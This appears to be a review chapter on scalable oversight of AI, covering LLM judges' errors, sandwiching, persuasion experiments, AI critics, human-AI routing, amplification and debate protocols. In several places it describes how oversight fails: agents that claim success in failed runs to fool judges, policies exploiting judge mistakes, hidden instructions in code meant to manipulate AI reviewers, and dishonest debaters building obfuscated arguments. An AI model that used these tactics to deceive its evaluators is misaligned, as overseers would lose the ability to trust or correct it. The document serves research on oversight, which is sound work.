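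Other graders are too lenient. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate a computer and found three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. For the strongest judges, the ratio was still about two to one. The judges relied far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they missed failed runs that ended with a claim of success.

Graders make mistakes even when they are told the right answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges, giving them questions, correct answers and another model's solutions. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time.

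### Panels that make the same mistakes

Taking a vote among several AI judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label was the majority verdict of 100 people. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, then *k* judges carry about as much information as

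$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 2.18. However many similar judges join the panel, the figure cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Human annotators also disagreed on some of the items, but Kohli estimates that little of the shortfall comes from items being hard for all the judges.

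Voting can still help when judges' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it did better than any single member. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for an existing judge.

A judge model with a different design may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities over permitted answers and writes no reasoning. The language models repeated 96.0% of the wrong verdicts on graded scales about which Jev was most confident, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. On all seven sets of graded criteria, the judges agreed with one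 another more than with the human labels. Part of this agreement may come from conventions that the human raters followed but the written criteria never mentioned. In that case, clearer criteria would help more than another judge.

### Valid statistics from an imperfect judge

Developers who know a judge's error rates can correct its average score. If a judge accepts a share *a* of right outputs and a share *b* of wrong ones, a system whose true accuracy is θ gets a raw score of

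$$p = a\theta + b(1 - \theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p - b}{a - b}.$$

A judge that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones gives a score of 60% to a system that is right half the time, and 84% to a system that is right 90% of the time. It overrates the weak system and underrates the strong one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this pattern and estimates the judge's two acceptance rates from a set of human labels.

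Those estimates are uncertain, so strict guarantees require many human labels. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) show how to certify that a system fails less often than some limit, using a small set of outputs labelled by humans and a large set labelled by the judge. Suppose the limit is 5%. If a system failed exactly 5% of the time, the judge above would reject 13% of its outputs, and most of those rejected would be right. With 10,000 judged outputs and 500 human labels, of which 100 mark wrong outputs, their formula requires a rejection rate below about 10.6% to keep the risk of certifying a bad system at 5%. Only a system that fails less than about 1% of the time would be expected to pass. With ten times as many human labels, that threshold would rise to about 3.4%. Feng and colleagues also prove that adding the judge improves on human labels alone only if the judge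 is accurate enough.

A judge's error rates can differ between kinds of output, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for this by estimating them separately for different groups. Error rates may also shift during training as the policy changes, so developers would have to keep measuring them. The correction applies only to averages, but a policy learns from individual verdicts, so it is still rewarded for a wrong patch that the judge accepts.

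### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a way to test whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task on which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, so the method is called *sandwiching*. The less able group works with the model and tries to reach the judgements that the more able group would give. The experts only check the result at the end. For example, people without medical training might try to get good health advice from GPT-3, and doctors would then assess it.

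A commenter on the proposal compared the non-experts to a business owner who needs a contract from a lawyer. He argued that people have faced this problem for centuries, and that business owners who know contract law still tend to get better contracts. Cotra conceded that such projects do not directly address the risk that a model will behave well only until training ends.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiment in a simplified form. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with a 52-billion-parameter chat model, which they could question freely. One set of questions, MMLU, came largely from school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, was about stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes, too little time to read a story.

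| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The results showed that people could get better answers using an unreliable model than the model gave when asked directly. But each task had only four participants, after the researchers excluded a fifth participant who did better alone than the model did. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which wouldn't be possible in real oversight. When their combined vote on MMLU reached the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was still wrong 19% of the time.

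Later work has been less encouraging about simple forms of help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two human studies on questions where participants were unlikely to know anything the model did not. Showing people opposing arguments, or having the model guide their research, gave no overall advantage over letting them consult a model freely. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a task without fixed answers, as in Cotra's proposal. Non-experts steer a model that turns their wishes into software requirements, and an expert who was not involved in the process evaluates the result.

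### Assistants that are consistently wrong

Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether this depends on how often the assistant has been right. Undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. Depending on the participant, the model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often participants adopted the assistant's answer in that fifth conversation.

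| Participant's position before the last conversation | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure; had learned the right answers so far | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure; had not learned them | 90% | 89% |
| Right and confident; had learned the right answers so far | 67% | 21% |
| Right and confident; had not learned them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. In the last two rows, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. An assistant that had been wrong every time talked 48% of people out of a correct answer they had felt almost certain of. When it stated its answer without arguing for it, 16% abandoned their correct answer.

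People had some ability to tell true answers from false ones. In their first conversation, on questions they had felt sure about, they switched to a contrary answer 84% of the time if it was true and 57% of the time if it was false.

These questions have right answers, so the results apply directly to evaluators, who seldom learn whether their verdicts were correct. However, the students had at most five minutes per conversation and were not supposed to look anything up. A paid reviewer with the source documents may resist misleading advice better. Developers could test this by adding such advice to the trial run. *EduPanel* (2026) uses this kind of design with 12 experts, who rate teaching videos and then rate them again with AI scores, some of which the researchers have deliberately made wrong by at least two points.

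### AI against expert persuaders

In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used much stronger human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how far ratings moved, on average, towards the persuader's side, compared with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

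| Human persuaders | Number | Movement in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters did not match the AI even with bonuses and hours of paid preparation, or after about eight more hours with a tool that let them practise against it. They matched it only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed. This cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

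The experiment doesn't give a false positive rate for evaluators, because policy proposals have no correct answer and someone who moves 13 points after hearing good arguments may have judged well. Its evidence about facts is more relevant. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. An evaluator who reads a long answer full of specific claims may similarly miss inaccuracies and be swayed by the number of claims, so a trial run should use outputs as long and as dense as those the model will produce.

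## Giving human evaluators help from AI

If a trial run shows that reviewers accept too many bad patches, developers can give the reviewers an AI assistant. It can split the review into smaller questions, point out possible bugs, or take over the patches it is sure about and leave the rest to people. Splitting suits work that is too long or complicated for one person to take in, if people can judge the parts separately. Pointing out flaws suits work whose flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as a program that fails on one unusual input. Sharing the work suits large numbers of similar judgements, if the AI's confidence predicts well which ones it will get wrong. In all three cases, the assistant can also mislead the reviewers.

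### Splitting a question into parts

In *iterated amplification*, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI system, and the system then learns to give the same answers on its own. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the method on five kinds of puzzle. One is equivalent to a puzzle with 64 numbered lockers, each containing a slip with a locker number, where no number appears twice. A player goes from locker 5 to the locker named on its slip, then to the one named there, and so on. The task is to work out where the player will be after 40 moves. Suppose a person may make only three enquiries, each either reading one slip or asking the AI one question.

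At first the AI's answers are random, so the person has to read the slips and can work out only two or three moves. Once the AI has learned these answers, the person can work out seven moves by asking it where three moves lead, asking where three more lead, and reading one slip. Once the AI has learned the answers for up to seven moves, the person can use it to work out up to 15, and repeating this extends the limit to 31 and then 63. To answer the original question, the person asks the AI where 20 moves from locker 5 lead, and then where 20 more lead.

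A person could not supervise every question, so four processes run side by side:

1. A person answers some questions with the AI's help, and the developers record what the person asks and how they combine the replies.
2. A second model learns to predict these decisions.
3. The second model takes the person's place and, with the AI's help, answers many more questions.
4. The AI learns to give the same answers directly, without splitting the question.

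The AI learned the puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting per puzzle, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program stood in for the person and always split the questions properly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can split up real tasks.

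One example of a real task is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person could have copies of the AI compare the costs, estimate how well each design serves particular groups, and look for risks. Each of these questions can be split into smaller ones. The person still has to weigh the answers, and the AI would learn these value judgements along with the facts. Dividing the work this way doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only slightly better than one, their answer is still worth learning from.

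### Recursive reward modelling

In the puzzles, the AI learned to reproduce answers. *Recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses AI help to produce rewards. Their example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Ordinary RLHF would require people to read a whole novel for every rating, so the developers start with something easier:

1. They train assistants, using human feedback, to summarise a plot, describe how a character develops or check the grammar. Most educated people can judge this work.
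2. People rate novels with the help of the assistants' reports, and the novelist trains on a reward model fitted to those ratings.
3. Systems trained in this way help people to evaluate the next, more difficult task.

The assistants' reports have to cover everything that matters. If no report covers the quality of the dialogue, the AI writing the novel may change the dialogue in any way that raises its score on other aspects. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose a list of aspects to check and another look for anything missing from it.

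They left open whether mistakes grow from one step to the next. In the locker puzzle, mistakes could grow because each longer answer depends on two shorter ones. If 99% of the AI's answers about three moves were right, and training did nothing to reduce the errors, its answers about 63 moves would be right with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%.

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) proposes training a stronger AI to break a task into parts that a human-level AI can easily judge. This would spare people the difficult job of splitting up the task, but the stronger AI might choose parts that each look fine separately but have a flaw in how they fit together.

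### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's plan, arguing that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He adapted the philosopher John Searle's story of a person who knows only English and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. Together, the person and the rules can hold a conversation in Chinese, but the person does not understand it and could not get the system to order a dish they like. Yudkowsky argued that, similarly, honest workers who each carry out a small part of a procedure cannot keep the result honest if none of them understands the whole.

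Yudkowsky imagined a series of agents that each work for one day, starting with arithmetic and reaching algebra by evening. He doubted that they could invent an advanced, calculus-based method for training neural networks without carrying out steps that none of them understood. In that case, none of them could tell whether the result served a good or bad purpose.

Christiano replied that his plan did not rely on the principle that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, systems become misaligned when some process within them optimises for the wrong thing. He plans to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still together carry out harmful optimisation, and that the plan would then fail. The plan also depends on solving two problems he considered hard.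 A stronger overseer must be able to tell when a weaker agent has chosen an action for its harmful side effects, and developers must be able to prevent rare but disastrous mistakes. He said he would largely lose hope in the approach if he became convinced that either problem was impossible to solve.

The reply makes the plan coherent, but it depends on a condition that Christiano did not yet know how to check. He and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much thinking people can split into steps that others can inspect. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who can reason aloud about Go but cannot learn from playing it lacks part of what makes people intelligent. Christiano hoped to settle this by experiment. The locker puzzle doesn't help, because anyone who knows the rule for splitting the question understands the whole procedure. A better test would use a task that no participant understands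 as a whole and have experts judge the result afterwards.

### Pointing out flaws

Reviewers may not need to split up a patch if an AI can show them the faulty line. A *critic* is a model that looks for errors in another model's output and reports them to the evaluator. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise short summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the useful criticism was that the kingdom is in a video game.

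Labellers listed as many flaws in each summary as they could find, and those who also saw eight criticisms from a model listed about 50% more. They might have been accepting bad criticisms, so the researchers had other labellers write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and then judge the criticisms people made of them. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and still only 45% of the time with it. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest.

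Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but their ability to explain flaws did not clearly catch up with their ability to detect them. A model may therefore detect a problem but fail to describe it, leaving a reviewer with only the model's verdict, which is harder to check than an explanation.

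Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to programs written by ChatGPT. The researchers trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs, trying to choose ones that an existing critic sometimes missed, and described each bug. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. On code that contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the critic's reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

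The critic also invented problems and complained about trivial ones more often than people did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues made the balance adjustable by generating 28 candidate reviews and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + w \times \text{number of comments},$$

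where a larger *w* favours longer reviews. They did not know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who started from the critic's draft wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and invented fewer problems than the critic did. They were no more thorough than the critic by itself.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who read the report agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without reports, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison makes the critic look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out, and the second raters had read its reports. But it suggests that a single rating misses many serious problems. McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy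 on the improved ratings, so they had to assume that catching more bugs leads to better code.

### False alarms and unchecked criticism

Newer AI reviewers miss few bugs in short programs, but they still reject some correct code, especially when asked to explain their verdicts or suggest fixes. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six of these reviewers. They rejected 10.6% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they also had to explain it, and 16.0% when they had to give both an explanation and a fix. They accepted about 1% of faulty programs in every case. An earlier study of five other models found a much larger average increase in wrong rejections, of 18.8 percentage points.

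False alarms matter more when fewer patches are faulty. Suppose a critic with these error rates, rejecting 16% of good patches and accepting about 1% of bad ones, reviews 200 patches, of which 60 are bad. It rejects about 59 bad patches and 22 good ones, so 73% of its warnings are right. If the agent improves until only ten of the 200 patches are bad, the critic rejects those ten and about 30 good ones, so only a quarter of its warnings are right. Reviewers may start to ignore warnings just as the remaining bugs become harder to find.

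One way to reduce false alarms is to combine several AI reviews. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study of 1,000 code changes in which this improved F1, a score that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, by up to 43.67%. Another way is to have a second model check the critic's comments. *HalluJudge* (2026) does this at the software company Atlassian by looking for comments that do not fit the code under review. Its best versions reach an F1 of 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

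*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI should replace human inspection, but concedes that reviewers from the same model family as the model that wrote the code may also share its blind spots. It recommends consensus among several different models. This will probably help less than the number of models implies, since Kohli's panel of nine judges was equivalent to only about two independent votes. *The End of Code Review* also warns that someone could hide instructions in the code to manipulate an AI reviewer, an attack that does not work on people.

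A critic can help a model more capable than itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a stronger model's first answers were right 71.67% of the time, and 75.00% after it revised them using a weaker model's criticisms. But with the worst criticisms, the stronger model eventually did slightly worse than with none, even when it had 16 attempts at each problem.

If people can judge neither an answer nor a criticism of it, an AI can criticise the criticism. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) compares such chains of criticism with a majority vote among simpler judgements that take the same total effort. This comparison is sensible for any form of help, since the same money could have paid for more raters.

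People do not always check what a critic tells them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some AI reviewers opened the papers' code and found errors there, which several scientists said a human reviewer would not have done. But some of the scientists did not look at the code themselves, and one checked the claims with another AI system.

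Sharing an AI critic can also make raters' judgments more alike. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages were close (5.25 and 5.75), but the people who read the critique barely disagreed. The trial is too small to prove that the critique caused this, but if it did, agreement between raters who use the same critic is weak evidence that they are right.

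Better displays may help people check more. In a short test, participants found more faulty AI-written explanations with *ExCritique* (2026), a visual tool for examining such explanations, than with a simpler tool.

### Sharing the work between people and an AI rater

Humans and AI can divide the work by type of task. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people criticise a model's descriptions of videos and the model rewrites them. Since the new description depends on the criticism, people have to find every error and explain how to fix it.

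Another approach is to route each item to whichever rater, human or AI, is more likely to get it right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini. The gold label for each sentence, "accurate" or "inaccurate", was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers. The human raters were 475 people recruited online, with no special training in fact-checking.

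The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. It divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of runs that agreed with this verdict. When confidence was above 62%, they accepted the AI's verdict. Otherwise, they used the human raters' majority verdict.

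| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Single human raters | 75.1% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI, with low-confidence sentences routed to people | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The researchers routed 280 sentences to people. On these, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The improvement over the AI alone should therefore be

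$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) = 0.146 \times 10.8 \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points},$$

which matches the rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. It amounts to about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same data, so a new set of sentences might show a smaller gain, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

The human majority was less accurate than it would have been if raters made independent mistakes. Each sentence had about five ratings. If five raters are each right with probability *p* = 0.751, independently of one another, at least three are right with probability

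$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2 = 0.239 + 0.396 + 0.263 \approx 0.90.$$

The observed figure was 80.6%, so the raters' errors must cluster on the same sentences. An appendix to the paper gives 84.7%, still well short of 90%. Ties and uneven numbers of ratings probably explain only a little of the gap.

Routing works because people and the AI find different sentences difficult. On the 1,638 sentences that the AI kept, it was right about 92% of the time, and the human majority about 82%. But the AI made about 125 mistakes on those sentences, and under routing no person would see them, so even perfect raters on the other 280 sentences could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. A policy in training could learn to exploit the AI's mistakes. Developers could look for them by having people check a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts.

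### Displays that caused over-reliance

The AI rater can also help the people who judge the routed sentences, although it is less accurate than they are on those sentences. Jain and colleagues showed different parts of its output to separate groups of raters. They counted a display as causing *over-reliance* if, when the AI's verdict was wrong, raters did worse with the display than without help. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences.

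| What raters saw | All | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | clearly worse |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

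Only the search results with quotations improved overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences. For overall accuracy to be 69.8%, raters must have been right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% without help. Adding a confidence score did not prevent this over-reliance, and a verdict with a confidence score caused it even without the reasoning. A verdict alone did not clearly cause it. People may have largely ignored the two opposing cases, which were twice as long as any other display and resembled a one-round debate.

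Every assisted group saw warnings that the AI could be wrong. The researchers also offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, with or without AI help, and raters still relied too much on the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Changing what raters see looks more promising than warning them or paying them for accuracy.

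### Why the help stopped working

The increase from 89.3% to 91.3% came from a further experiment, in which 264 people judged sentences with the search results and quotations. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 routed sentences, compared with 71.3% for people without help in the first experiment. But the researchers let everyone who had taken part before join the new experiment, and they acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement.

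A later experiment, which tested people with and without help at the same time, supports this suspicion. By then, single raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%. Adding the search results and quotations barely changed this (90.5%), but the fullest display, with the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 88.9%. On the routed sentences, single raters were right 74.1% of the time without help and 70.0% with this display.

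A likely explanation is that practised raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations added little. Following the AI's verdict was also more likely to mean giving up a right answer, because the raters had become more accurate while the AI had not changed. On the routed sentences, inexperienced raters were more accurate than the AI by about 7 percentage points, and practised raters by about 14.

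A more accurate AI would again change how much raters gain from its help, so developers who use such help need to repeat the trial whenever the raters or the assistant improve, and include a group without help each time. If Jain and colleagues had compared the assisted raters only with the first group, they could have credited the AI with what people had learned by themselves.

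## Setting the rules of a debate between two AI systems

An AI assistant that argues only for its own verdict can mislead the person it helps. In a debate, a second AI system has a reason to look for the first one's mistakes. Whether it can expose them depends on the rules, which determine what each side must commit to, who chooses the next claim to examine, and which question the judge must finally answer. Most research on these rules consists of theorems about idealised debaters and judges.

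### Narrowing the dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game:

1. Two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob, receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

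"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which someone asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure after each of these statements and still be wrong, so the debate should continue until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument and skips everything else, such as the beaches. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali was a good enough counter to her original choice.

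*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same narrowing could help someone review a software patch. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. Bob disputes a single step, which calls a library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs.

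After training, the AI can answer questions without a debate. Irving and colleagues expected a reward model to take over most of the judging, as in RLHF. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. The researchers say that only experiments can settle whether the claim holds in a given setting. The debaters also need some evidence that they cannot fake. For example, they cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

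### What the PSPACE result means

To see how far debate could extend a judge's reach in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a fast but limited computer program. Alone, the program can answer only easy questions. If an AI system supplies answers with evidence, the program can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. With an opponent present, it can settle whether Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply:

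$$\exists x \; \forall y : \; H(q, x, y) = 1.$$

In words, there is some statement *x* by Alice such that the judge *H* accepts her answer to question *q* whatever Bob replies (*y*). Each further turn adds another "there is some" or "whatever" to this condition. If the number of turns can grow moderately with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in *PSPACE*, the set of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These include finding the best move in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

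A debate over a count of prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle such a question. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The rules require her to split her count in two, and she says there are 97 below 512 and 76 above. The true figures are 97 and 75, so Bob disputes the upper half, and Alice has to split that half too. Ten splits narrow her error to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a thousand splits would be enough.

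But Bob has to know which half contains the error, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The best method Irving and colleagues cite would need about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps for primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far more than any computer could perform. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, whatever computation that takes, and that the judge's final check is always right. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem only as an analogy. It suggests that the judge's weakness need not limit what debaters can learn, but it doesn't show that real debaters would find the winning arguments.

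### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates with human debaters and judges, many of them about physics problems. Dishonest debaters exploited loopholes, and the researchers changed the rules to close them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The remedy for AI debaters is *cross-examination*. The system saves a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, and the opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know where the debate went next, so it cannot adjust its answer to suit.

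They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that it has smaller factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these two statements must be false. If an honest debater could always tell which, they could find the factors by repeating the question for other values of *X*, but cryptography relies on such numbers being hard to factor.

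In this example a judge might notice that the dishonest argument depends on a much harder problem than the honest one. The researchers had more trouble with physics questions about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They could construct misleading arguments for all the physics questions they studied. To do this, a debater chooses a related statement that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater asserts the statement, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this with further statements. Eventually the debater has enough false statements to support the conclusion, scattered among true ones, without needing to know which are which.

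The judge cannot reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. An expert may know an answer from experience with many similar problems, but has to justify it to a layperson in small steps. One honest argument had about 30 parts with less than half of it spelled out. If an argument had 60 necessary steps and the judge were independently 99% sure of each, the judge could be only 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, sure of the conclusion. A dishonest opponent can then say that there must be a mistake somewhere, just as an honest one would about an obfuscated argument. Checking a few steps doesn't help much, because a judge who checks 50 random steps out of 1,000 has only a 5% chance of finding a single false one.

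Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might be trustworthy only where random checks would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to make its conclusion false. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument. Their worked examples show that an honest debater cannot always point to the error in a false argument, but they don't show how often trained AI debaters would use arguments whose errors are this hard to find.

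### Writing out every step

One way to avoid the problem is to require Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person can judge. If a step is wrong, Bob can find it by checking them all, and the judge looks only at the step Bob disputes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that an honest debater can then win with a moderate (polynomial) amount of computation, even against a liar who uses exponentially more. The method is *doubly efficient* because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

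Their protocols also allow for human answers that vary. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the procedure. At each step, Alice states the probability that the answer is yes. She and Bob jointly generate a random number, which neither can rig, and it determines the answer with which the argument continues. Bob can stop the debate and challenge her probability, and the judge then estimates the right one by sampling many answers. In one respect this is still far from practical. The number of samples is

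$$192\,d^2 \log 100, \qquad d = \lceil 150K \rceil,$$

where *K* measures how strongly small errors in the steps can affect the final result. At *K* = 1 this is more than 19 million samples to settle one challenge. The researchers chose these constants to make a proof work, so a usable version might need far fewer.

The requirement to write everything out is harder to relax. For a patch, Alice would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short in a form an AI system can follow can be impossibly long in a form people can judge. The original debate rules avoided this by expanding only the disputed parts, but that also made obfuscation possible.

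### Making the opponent estimate probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, describes a debate that expands only some parts of the argument but changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

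Suppose Alice's claim depends on 100 parts and one is false, but nobody knows which. Under the original rules, Bob has to pick one and will probably pick a true one. Under the new rules, he can give each part a probability of 99%. Alice cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong unless she knows where the flaw is, so she no longer benefits from not knowing.

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a correct argument. If all 100 parts are true, an estimate of 99% for each is only one point too low, but together the estimates allow for the possibility that a part is false. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in these probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this *stability*. For a patch, Alice could provide enough tests that the code would probably still be right even if some of them proved little.

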